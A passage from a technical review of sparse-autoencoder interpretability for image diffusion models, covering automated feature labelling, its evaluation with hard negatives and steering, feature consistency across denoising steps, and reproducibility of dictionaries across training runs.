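Shabalin and colleagues compared their SAEs with ITDA, a method that Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) introduced for language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. ITDA builds its dictionary from the model's own activation vectors, scaled to length one, instead of learning directions by gradient descent. It goes through the data, tries to rebuild each new vector from the existing entries, and adds the vector to the dictionary if the squared error is above a threshold.

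ITDA rebuilds a vector with matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry that correlates most strongly with the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has used its allowed number of entries. In the toy case for TopK, the best single entry for (3, 5) was (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. If ITDA's threshold were 0.2, it would add (3, 5) to that dictionary, rescaled to (0.51, 0.86).

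Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries in about 1% of the time that SAEs take to train. Each entry has a known source, which for FLUX.1 is one patch of one generated image. Shabalin and colleagues found that ITDA, using a related pursuit algorithm, generally reconstructed layer 18 activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

### The explainer and the judge

The naming and testing procedure has two steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed both:

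1. The explainer receives the images on which a feature fires most strongly, with the active places painted blue. It describes what the paint covers in each image and then writes a label for the common pattern.
2. The judge receives the label and one image, again with blue paint, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the label fits.

Shabalin and colleagues adapted this test from detection scoring for language models, in which a judge model reads passages and decides which ones match a feature's explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) pairs detection with fuzzing, in which the judge sees marked words and decides whether they fit the explanation. The FLUX.1 judge's task is closer to fuzzing because it sees where the feature fires. Marking these regions is an advantage over CLIP scores for whole images, which underrate features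 such as the one for animal print.

The bigger change is that Shabalin and colleagues scored each feature only on its strongest examples. Every image the judge saw activated the feature, so the score estimates how often the label fits when the feature is strongly active. It can't measure sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the label fits.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of why that matters. A unit fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit every image on which the unit fires, so a test that uses only those images gives both a perfect score. Intersection over union also counts the images on which the unit does not fire, and it gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

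They then tested 18 evaluation measures by taking correct labels and counting randomly chosen extra images as matches, which doubled the number of matches. A score based only on the images that activate a unit never fell, while the correlation between labels and activations fell for 99.9% of units.

The judge's prompt is meant to discourage broad labels: it instructs the model to be very critical and to give vague or general descriptions a low score. But a label can be precisely worded and still be too broad for its feature. If a feature responds to fire engines but not to tomatoes, "red objects" is too broad, but the judge can't tell that from one picture of a fire engine, which the label clearly describes.

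Leaving out inactive features also makes a dictionary look better than it is. The SAEs trained before whitening was introduced might have scored well because their few active features seemed interpretable, even though more than 99% of the dictionary was useless.

### SAE, ITDA and neuron scores

SAE and ITDA features scored similarly, and both generally scored higher than individual neurons from the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers. A few neurons, however, scored exceptionally high. These neurons fired on connected areas of the image with a fixed meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues thought they probably help cause what appears there.

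On visual inspection, ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, whereas SAE features represented objects such as hats and faces and covered more of the relevant pixels. The score did not reflect this difference because it measures only whether a label fits. A feature for green deserves full marks for the label "green", even if it is useless to someone who wants to edit hats.

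The visual comparison also relied on strongly activating images, so it has the same gap as the score. If an ITDA entry came from a patch of a red coat and its top images are all red, both a person and Gemini might label it "red". Those images wouldn't show whether the entry fails to activate on most other red things.

Similar scores are weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured what affects automatic scores for language-model SAEs in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance, and in the case where it reached 11%, the choice of text accounted for 50%. Even with detection, the most stable of their four measures, the ten highest-scoring features from one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another draw about as little as chance would predict. They compared three kinds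 of SAE, so the results may not apply to the larger contrast between SAEs and neurons.

### Easy and hard negatives

A stricter test would include negatives, meaning images on which the feature doesn't fire. The result then depends heavily on which negatives the tester chooses. Suppose a feature fires only on fire engines and has the label "red objects". The tester shows a judge ten images of fire engines and ten negatives, and the judge says whether the label fits each one.

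With ten random negatives, two of them red, the judge is right about all ten fire engines and eight of the negatives, so its accuracy is 18/20 = 90%. If the negatives are ten other red things, such as tomatoes and post boxes, the judge is wrong about all of them and accuracy falls to 50%. The table adds a correct label and an absurd one, assuming that the random images show no fire engines or kittens.

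| Images besides the ten fire engines | "red objects" | "fire engines" | "kittens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ten random images, two of them red | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| ten other red things | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If a label fits all the activating images and a share $q$ of an equal number of negatives, its accuracy is $1 - q/2$. With random negatives, a label that is too broad therefore still scores high if it fits few random images. "Vehicles" would also be too broad for the fire-engine feature, but if only 2% of random images show a vehicle, it scores 99%.

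Hard negatives, which resemble the activating images, expose this error. But used alone, they would give "red objects" and "kittens" the same score, although "red objects" is far more informative. Labels should be tested on both kinds of negatives, with a separate score for each, and two studies' accuracies are comparable only if their negatives are equally hard. The procedure for FLUX.1 corresponds to the first row, where the broad label and the correct one both score 100%.

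Adding negatives to this procedure would take some care, because an image on which the feature is inactive has no blue paint, and a judge could identify it without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a similar leak in stored fuzzing tests for language models. The negatives averaged 3.6 marked words and the positives 1.9, and a rule that only counted marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Chen didn't find that the judges used this clue, and removing it left the score of the one retested judge unchanged. Still, an explanation could score highly on such a test without being good.

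Shabalin and colleagues warn that their procedure may pick up on simple properties of an image, such as colour, and leave the question to future work. They cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which found that automatic scores can be similar for trained and random networks. In their own results, a dictionary of mostly colours, textures and regions scored as well as one with more objects. This is consistent with their concern but doesn't prove it, because the ITDA labels may have been correct.

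### Better labels from contrast and steering

Two studies from 2026 improve how a vision-language model writes labels, though both tested image classifiers or encoders rather than generators.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the explainer hard negatives. For each activating image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image on which the unit fires less than its average. The explainer then describes what the activating images have that the hard negatives lack. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, this produced 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 from activating images alone. The correlation between the labels and the features' activations rose by up to 18%.

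They also use the contrast to choose among candidate labels. With $p$ and $n$ as the CLIP vectors of an activating image and its negative, both of length one, they compute

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot n)\,n$$

which removes some or all of what the two images share. The winning label is the one most similar to a weighted sum of these vectors. One feature's top images nearly all contained spiders, and the older methods called it "spider" or "garden spider". The negatives contained spiders and insects without webs, so the new method chose "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. Subtraction can also go too far. For an elephant feature, the negatives were other animals from the same habitat, and full subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) gave "elephant tree", a plant. Half the subtraction gave "African elephant".

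*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) shows how to label a feature without any images that activate it. A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model that takes those vectors as input. Ferrando and colleagues give the encoder a blank white image, add one feature's decoder direction at every position, and ask the language model to describe what the image highlights. In a hybrid version, they give the model the five images that most activate the feature, with the same steering applied.

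To test a label, they had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate images from it and compared the feature's activations on these images and on random photographs. The resulting score, AUROC, is the probability that the feature fires more strongly on a generated image than on a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. They also measured the CLIP similarity between the label and the active parts of the feature's top images. The table covers 1,000 features of the encoder in Gemma 3.

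| Source of the label | AUROC | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| top images | 0.740 | 0.190 |
| steering on a blank image | 0.691 | 0.186 |
| both | 0.806 | 0.193 |
| steering with a random direction | 0.439 | 0.179 |

The random directions are a useful control because their labels should have nothing to do with the features. For these directions, AUROC falls below chance, but CLIP similarity, which uses only activating images, hardly drops. CLIP scores vary little in general, but the result still suggests that tests without non-activating images can miss bad labels.

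Steering also helps when a feature's top images share a distracting object. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features whose steering labels and top-image labels differed most in how well they located the active area. For InternVL3's encoder, 125 of these features got a background label from steering but an animal label from top images with a coloured overlay. That number fell to 19 when a mask hid the inactive patches. The blue paint in the FLUX.1 study also leaves the rest of the picture visible, so its labels may contain similar mistakes.

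Labels from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. However, the largest model described a bird in flight when given the blank image without steering, while the two smaller ones correctly described the image as blank.

Both studies' tests on generated images can catch the "red objects" error, because most images generated from that label would show something other than a fire engine and the feature would not fire. But the negatives are still random photographs, so a label that is too narrow can pass. Suppose a feature that fires equally on all red things is labelled "fire engines". It fires on every generated image, and if two in ten random photographs are red, AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the negatives were other red things, AUROC would be 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias towards narrow labels in tests that rely on generated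 images. Bouanani and colleagues also correlate activations with label scores across ordinary photographs, which can penalise both errors, but only if the collection includes enough close alternatives.

Using steering to name features in FLUX.1 itself would mean describing how the generated picture changes, which depends on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature had an effect with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person", so a label based on the second prompt would have missed the feature's meaning.

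Any such label would also need a judge that compares pictures with and without steering. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) made this kind of comparison for interventions on FLUX.1 Schnell. Annotators saw pairs of images generated from the same seed and answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention had produced the change. In the five experiments with three annotators, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.71 and 0.80. A vision-language model labelled the same pairs as an additional rater. The unaltered picture is a hard negative because it has the same prompt and starting noise and differs only through the intervention.

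## Consistency of Stable Diffusion features across denoising steps, noise and prompts

SDXL Turbo's features can steer runs of several denoising steps, but their labels come from images made in a single step. Other Stable Diffusion models often take 50 steps. A label that fits a feature early on, when the input is mostly noise, may be wrong once the picture is almost finished.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) labelled features separately at different steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They generated images in 50 steps and recorded activations at the first step, where the input is pure noise ($t = 1$), the middle step ($t = 0.5$) and the last ($t = 0$). They trained a separate SAE for each of three U-net blocks at each of these steps, with 5,120 features and $k$ set to 10 or 20.

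### Labels from overlapping regions

Tinaz and colleagues named the features using the same kind of overlap score as *GAN Dissection*. They generated images from 40,000 new prompts and used a set of vision models to name and outline the objects in each finished image. They added an object's name to a feature's list if the region where the feature fired and the object's outline had an intersection over union above 0.5. In one dictionary, the list for feature 2699 contained "lawn", "golf course", "grass" and "football field".

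The vision models could output any object name, whereas *GAN Dissection* used a fixed list. But a style has no outline, so Tinaz and colleagues chose their style features partly by looking at top-activating examples. The rule also ignores pictures that contain a lawn but don't activate the feature, so a label doesn't measure sensitivity.

Labels were least precise at the first step. The average similarity between the words on a feature's list and the list's mean was 0.588 at the first step and 0.664 at the last. But in the middle block, the SAE with $k = 20$ explained more of the variance at the first step (63.3%) than at the last (57.3%). Choosing among these dictionaries by explained variance would therefore have favored the one with the least precise labels.

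### Layout before the first step is complete

Tinaz and colleagues then used the labels to predict where objects would appear. At each position in the grid, they took the strongest features and averaged the word vectors of the objects listed for those features. A position counted as "church" if its average was close enough to the vector for "church". They did this for the nouns in 5,000 test prompts and compared the predicted regions with outlines of the objects in the finished images.

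In the middle block, the predictions reached an intersection over union of about 0.26 during the first step, before the program had removed any noise. At that point, the model's estimate of the final image was still a blur with no recognisable objects. Measured accuracy rose until about halfway through denoising and then levelled off. By the last step, the predictions were often better than the outlines used to score them, so the true accuracy may have kept rising.

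A score of 0.26 means that two regions of equal size share about 41% of their area. How good that is depends on the size of the object. Marking a random half of the picture scores about 0.33 for an object that fills half of it, while marking a random tenth scores about 0.05 for an object that fills a tenth. A prompt also makes some layouts more likely, since skies are usually at the top and roads at the bottom. A useful control would compare each prediction with an image generated from the same prompt but a different seed. If the score stayed at 0.26, the features would reflect what the prompt usually produces, not the layout of the particular image. Tinaz and colleagues compared the score only across steps, blocks and runs with and without the prompt.

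### Interventions at early, middle and late steps

Steering gives stronger evidence that the features affect layout. For ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move the object into a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the decoder directions of its features inside that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. A segmentation model then located the object's centre, which would fall in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance.

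They also tried to change the style of 1,000 images by adding one feature's direction everywhere, and tested three features at each stage. They counted an edit as a success if it raised the CLIP similarity between the image and the words on the feature's list by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change in CLIP similarity | LPIPS of style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
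| early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| late | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits could move objects, but attempts to change the style mostly rearranged the scene, which explains the high LPIPS. In the middle stage, style edits worked and left the layout mostly intact. Trying to put a book in the top left at this stage turned a teacup there into a book but didn't move the large book already in the picture. Late edits changed only fine texture.

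The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair, because the layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, and the late stage covered only half as many steps as each of the others. Weak steering probably doesn't explain the failure in the middle stage, though, because those edits visibly distorted the images without moving the objects. The style scores are harder to interpret. Any rise in CLIP similarity counts as a success, so an edit that changes the picture at random could succeed about half the time, and the experiment had no control with random directions.

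### Why one label may not fit every step

Feature 1722 is the clearest example of a label that predicts a feature's causal effect at one denoising stage but not another. Its top-activating examples have a cartoon look and would have suggested the label "cartoon" in both the early and middle stages. Adding more of the feature in the middle stage made images more cartoonish. In the early stage, no strength did this consistently, and the composition changed instead.

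Strictly speaking, these are different features, because each step has its own dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues matched style features across steps by the similarity of their word lists. An early edit could therefore fail because the image's style isn't yet determined or because the early feature is a poor match for the later one, and we can't tell which using separate dictionaries.

A shared dictionary removes the matching problem, but a feature's effect can still change. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, explain this with a linear approximation. If $f$ is a feature's decoder direction, adding a small amount $\alpha$ of it at step $t$ changes the network's noise estimate by

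$$\Delta \epsilon \approx \alpha\, J_t f$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how the rest of the network responds to small changes at that step. The direction $f$ is the same throughout, but $J_t$ depends on the step, the prompt and the current image.

Lei and Yao trained one SAE on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. For each concept, they compared the five features most associated with it at each step with the top five at the start. In block down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 as denoising went on. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, some features in down.2.1 were active early and then faded, while others in up.0.1 became active later.

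A hypothetical feature fires on the lower half of the picture, where the ground will be, in early denoising steps, and on grainy surfaces such as gravel and knitwear in late ones. Its top-activating examples from the last step would suggest the label "grainy texture". Someone who relied on that label and steered with the feature at the first step would expect a rougher surface but might get a different horizon.

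### Separate dictionaries for each layer and step

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a separate SAE for each layer and denoising step, on real photographs with added noise and an empty prompt. It averaged the activations over each picture. Its main score uses the photographs' class labels, such as dog and cat breeds. For each of 1,000 strongly activating features, it calculates the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten images that activate it most. A lower value is meant to indicate a purer feature.

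The best noise level and the best layer both depended on the photographs. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, pet features were purest at level 25, with a score of 8.59 compared with 8.94 at level 200 (lower is purer). Features for Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, were purer at level 200, with a score of 8.17 compared with 9.35 at level 25. An upsampling layer gave the purest features for pets, while the bottleneck, the layer with the smallest grid, gave the purest features for Caltech-101 and the much larger ImageNet collection.

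This score has a serious weakness because it depends on class numbers, which are arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 equally scores 0.5, while an equal mix of breeds 1 and 37 scores 18. If the 37 breeds in the pet collection are numbered in order, ten random pets would score about 10, so 8.59 is only a modest improvement.

Kim and colleagues also trained small classifiers on pets, aircraft and Caltech-101. For pets, accuracy in the best layer was 88.6% at noise level 25 and 86.9% at level 200. Information about the breed is therefore present at both levels, though possibly in different directions. Because the classifiers used the generator's raw activations rather than the SAE features, these results don't establish whether any one feature keeps its meaning across noise levels.

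### One dictionary that takes the step into account

An SAE can also learn from all steps together. *SAeUron* (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, gave the SAE information about the current step as well. They worked with PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, and trained one SAE for each of its 28 layers. Before encoding an activation vector $x$, the SAE adjusts it:

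$$x' = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network learns the scale and shift for each noise level $t$. Activations from noisy and nearly clean images have very different distributions, and the adjustment lets a single dictionary handle both.

On new images, the average cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions also degraded generated images less. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, was 7.30 without an SAE, 7.93 with an ordinary SAE and 7.45 with TIDE.

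These measures all assess reconstruction. Huang and colleagues use example pictures to show what some features mean, such as near and far regions, Rococo buildings and an eagle's beak, but they don't test whether a feature's label holds across steps. The adjustment could even hide a change in meaning. Because the shift depends on the step, the same feature can fire on one pattern early and on another late, and the reconstruction may be good both times.

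The preprint by Huang and colleagues (2025) describes a term in the training loss that penalises differences between neighbouring denoising steps. A feature that changes little between steps could therefore result from the penalty rather than from the generator itself. They still found an abrupt change in the sparse features around the step where contours appear, so labels from before and after that point would be especially worth comparing.

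### Features that cover the whole process

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained an SAE on sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They joined the activations at one position from six of the 50 denoising steps into a single long vector. Each feature therefore has one activation for the whole sequence and a separate decoder direction for each of the six steps.

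Much of the activity at one step merely continues what was there before. To keep the SAE from spending its features on this, Yeung and colleagues fitted a linear prediction from each recorded step to the next and trained the SAE on what the prediction missed:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation vector at recorded step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ define the fitted prediction. Suppose a single activation takes the values 2, 4, 8 and 19, and the fitted rule doubles the previous value. The predictions for the last three steps are 4, 8 and 16, so the SAE receives 2, 0, 0 and 3, where the 3 is the part of the last value that the rule did not predict.

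This SAE explained less of the variance in the activations than an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequences (47% against 58%), but more of the variance in the residuals (31% against 18%). Which SAE ranks higher therefore depends on whether they have to reconstruct the activations or the residuals.

Yeung and colleagues also tested the timing of features by starting 290 images with one prompt, such as one for a cat, and switching to another, such as one for a tiger, at one of four known steps. A classifier then predicted the step from the change in feature activations over the edited object. Its accuracy was 45% with the new SAE and 31% with the ordinary one, compared with 25% by chance. Earlier switches cause larger changes, so the classifier could use the size of the change to identify the step. With size removed, accuracy was 54% and 27%, respectively.

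This is good evidence that the features indicate when something changed, but it doesn't show that they indicate what changed. When a classifier used five features to recognise nine kinds of edit, its average AUROC was 0.513, barely above chance. Separate SAEs for each step identified the time of the switch even better, with 63% accuracy, because each feature belongs to one step and so reveals the time regardless of its meaning. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning and causal role of their features remain open questions.

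The method also worked on a diffusion transformer that generates images from class names. Using five features, it found the time of a switch in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE like TIDE and 33% by chance. With the size of the change removed, the two methods performed equally well. The test did not track an individual labelled feature in either model to check whether its label still fit throughout denoising.

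### Testing one feature across prompts and noise

A more direct test fixes one feature and one denoising step, then varies the prompt and the generation seed. With $P$ prompts and $S$ seeds, let $a_{ps}$ be the feature's average activation over the image from prompt $p$ and seed $s$. The share of the variance that lies between prompts is

$$R = \frac{S \sum_p (\bar a_p - \bar a)^2}{\sum_p \sum_s (a_{ps} - \bar a)^2}$$

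where $\bar a_p$ is the average for one prompt and $\bar a$ the average over all images. If $R$ is close to 1, the activation depends mainly on the prompt and changes little with the noise.

Here is an invented example for a feature with the label "straw hat":

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a farmer in a straw hat | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| a bowl of fruit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
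| a woman in a straw hat on a beach | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |

The overall average is 2.89. The squared differences from it add up to 32.9, of which 29.6 comes from differences between prompts, so $R$ is about 90%. Some of this could be luck, since shuffling the nine values among the cells would give 25% on average. But only one in 28 ways of dividing them among the prompts gives an $R$ this high.

The feature clearly depends on the prompt, but it might respond to people, sunlight or straw instead of straw hats. Adding the prompt "a farmer with no hat" would help to separate these possibilities. If the feature scores 4, 4 and 4 on it, comparing the two farmer prompts shows that the label is almost certainly wrong. $R$ rises slightly to 91% despite this mistake, because the activation still depends on the prompt and hardly varies with the noise.

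Someone also has to look at the images, because a feature might respond to the word "hat" even when the model fails to draw one. A low $R$ doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is useless. A feature for objects on the left should vary with the seed, because the starting noise influences the layout. Tinaz and colleagues also found very consistent features with no apparent meaning, which fire in the same corner or along the same edge whatever the picture contains.

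Extending the test to denoising steps means recalculating the prompt averages at each step. If the straw-hat prompts score highest at early steps and the fruit-bowl prompt scores highest at later ones, one label can't describe the feature at both stages. This comparison requires all the steps to share one dictionary.

### Changing the seed, prompts and steps in SDXL

Lei and Yao ran a related test with their shared dictionary. For each of eight objects, they compared prompts that included the object with matching prompts that didn't, and listed the ten features whose activation differed most. They then repeated this with a different half of the prompts, other generation seeds or a different range of steps. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten with seven features in common score 7/13 = 0.54.

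| What changed | Shared dictionary, 50 steps | Separate SAEs for each block, one step |
|---|---|---|
| half of the prompts | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| generation seeds | 0.525 | 0.737 |
| range of steps | 0.735 | not applicable |

With the shared dictionary, changing the prompts replaced about one feature in ten, while changing the noise replaced about three in ten. Lei and Yao suspect that differences in the noise build up over 50 steps, and they average over several seeds in their other experiments. A feature list from a single seed would be an unreliable basis for labels in this model. The one-step SAEs were more consistent, but the two columns differ in both the dictionary and the number of steps, so we can't tell from the table which difference is responsible.

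The shared SAE also receives the current step as an input, much as in TIDE. Without this input, its score for a different range of steps fell only from 0.735 to 0.720. Giving an SAE the step seems to do little to keep the same features active on the same object.

The scores measure whether the same features recur, not whether their labels are correct. For example, feature 6223 was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and it activated over the animal's body in each case. Even if it appeared in the top ten for "horse" with every seed, "horse" would be too narrow a label.

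## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

Retraining the autoencoder with a new seed produces a new dictionary with its features in a different order, whereas changing the prompt or the generation seed leaves the dictionary unchanged. Feature 4977 adds tiger stripes in one SDXL Turbo dictionary, but the feature with that number in a second dictionary could do something unrelated. To check whether the tiger-stripe feature has returned, researchers first have to decide which of the 5,120 new features, if any, counts as the same one.

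### How to match two dictionaries

Most studies compare decoder directions. If $d_i$ is a direction in the old dictionary and $d'_j$ one in the new, their similarity is the cosine $S_{ij} = \cos(d_i, d'_j)$. The simplest score, mean maximum cosine, finds the nearest new neighbour of each of the $m$ old features and averages the results. One-to-one matching adds the rule that no new feature can be the partner of two old ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

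$$\text{mean maximum cosine} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j S_{ij}, \qquad \text{one-to-one score} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_i S_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

The two can differ a lot, as in this invented example with three features per dictionary:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Old 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Old 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The mean maximum cosine is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75)/3 = 0.87, and all three old features have a neighbour above 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. But old features 1 and 2 share a neighbour. The best one-to-one matching pairs each old feature with the new one of the same number. Its mean cosine is (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75)/3 = 0.67, and only two pairs pass the threshold. Perhaps the old dictionary had two near-duplicates for straw hats, and the new one has a single straw-hat feature plus something unrelated.

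The problem also appears when searching in the other direction, where the nearest old neighbours of the three new features have cosines of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.75, which again average 0.67. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) therefore average the two directions in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, which would give 0.77 here. The choice may matter less in large dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on a language model and got almost the same set of matched features, with an intersection over union of 0.978.

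A stricter rule also uses the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. Researchers run the one-to-one matching twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on the pixels of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48.28% of features had a decoder neighbour with a cosine above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.74% met the strict rule. Studies that use different rules can therefore report very different levels of stability for the same dictionaries.

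All these scores need to be compared with chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, does this by computing the one-to-one score for two random dictionaries of the same size. For dictionaries as large as SDXL Turbo's, with 5,120 directions in 1,280 dimensions, the chance score is only about 0.1. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is well short of a match. Even the 0.7 threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. *PhysSAE* also correlates the activation maps of matched features, because two features can have similar directions and still activate in different places. This check would suit image generators, where both SAEs can process the same images.

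### Archetypal dictionaries and the shared starting point

The main attempt to make image dictionaries repeatable used image encoders, which analyse pictures rather than generate them. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and other vision models in four runs that differed only in the seed. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the one-to-one score was 0.542. The researchers took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive and unrelated ones replace the rest. The average alone can't establish that, because the score would be about the same if every feature had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with its match.

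Their remedy ties the decoder directions to the data. They sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres in a fixed matrix $C$. Each decoder direction is then a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction in the relaxed version of the method:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the correction, whose size is limited. For example, centres (4, 0) and (0, 2) with weights 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (3, 0.5) before correction. These constraints keep an archetypal SAE's directions near the data, whereas an ordinary SAE can learn a direction in which no activation points. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 and explained 89.3% of the variance, against 89.5% for TopK.

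In *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a rival remedy, Brzozowski and Chung dispute the reason for this gain and attribute the stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared initialization. The evidence is in a companion paper, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). In the code that Fel and colleagues printed, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so every decoder direction starts at a cluster centre. Two runs with the same centres therefore have identical decoders, and so agree perfectly, before any training.

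Brzozowski and Chung tried to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, using a public notebook by Fel and colleagues that trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They also ran the test on one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160m. They report distances, which are subtracted from 1 in the table to give one-to-one cosine scores.

| SAE | DINOv2, score | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia, score | Pythia, explained variance |
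|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 57.3% | 0.800 | 93.7% |
| archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 54.2% | 0.830 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.888 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres is more repeatable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better. Starting each run from the same centres is therefore enough to produce high agreement between runs, and in these tests the archetypal constraint reduced that agreement.

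High agreement between runs that start from the same point is weak evidence about the features. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish it from what they call stabilization, in which runs start far apart and converge because the data lead them to the same solution. They tested this on Pythia by giving each archetypal SAE its own random weights $W$. The mean maximum cosine between runs rose from 0.12 to about 0.65 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.83 over the same number of tokens.

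Brzozowski and Chung also object to the cosine itself, because it measures angles from the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. DINOv2's cluster centres have a similar offset. The average cosine between them fell from 0.298 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the notebook or the public code library. It is still unclear how Fel and colleagues calculated the published scores, because those came from a much larger run on 1.28 million images.

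The evidence for shared initialization is strong, but more limited for images than for text. Brzozowski and Chung ran the decisive test, training an archetypal SAE from random starting weights, only on the language model. The image experiment covers one class of images, and its dictionaries explain 54–57% of the variance, compared with 89% in the original study. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

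Archetypal SAEs also did better than TopK SAEs on a test that doesn't measure repeatability. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20 and checked whether some feature could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. A feature that never fired would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so TopK did little better than the top of that range. The ablation didn't test whether an ordinary SAE with a fixed initialization would get the same benefit.

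### Which features return in language models

The most detailed evidence on retraining comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched both encoder and decoder directions between SAEs trained with different random seeds. The SAEs shared a higher proportion of their features when the model was smaller, or when the SAEs themselves were smaller on the same model. In large SAEs the proportion could be as low as 30%. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reports that over 30% of features still differ under a looser rule, which counts two features as the same if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair them. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, so one training run probably misses some interpretable features.

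Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a penalty on the activations, but Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the settings they selected. The first result would weaken the image and music studies that use TopK if it applied to them. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the conflict. Training does not push dead features towards a common solution, so including or excluding them changes the score.

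Gerasimov and colleagues examined individual features instead of averages. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and took one as the reference. For each of its features they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near that value. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

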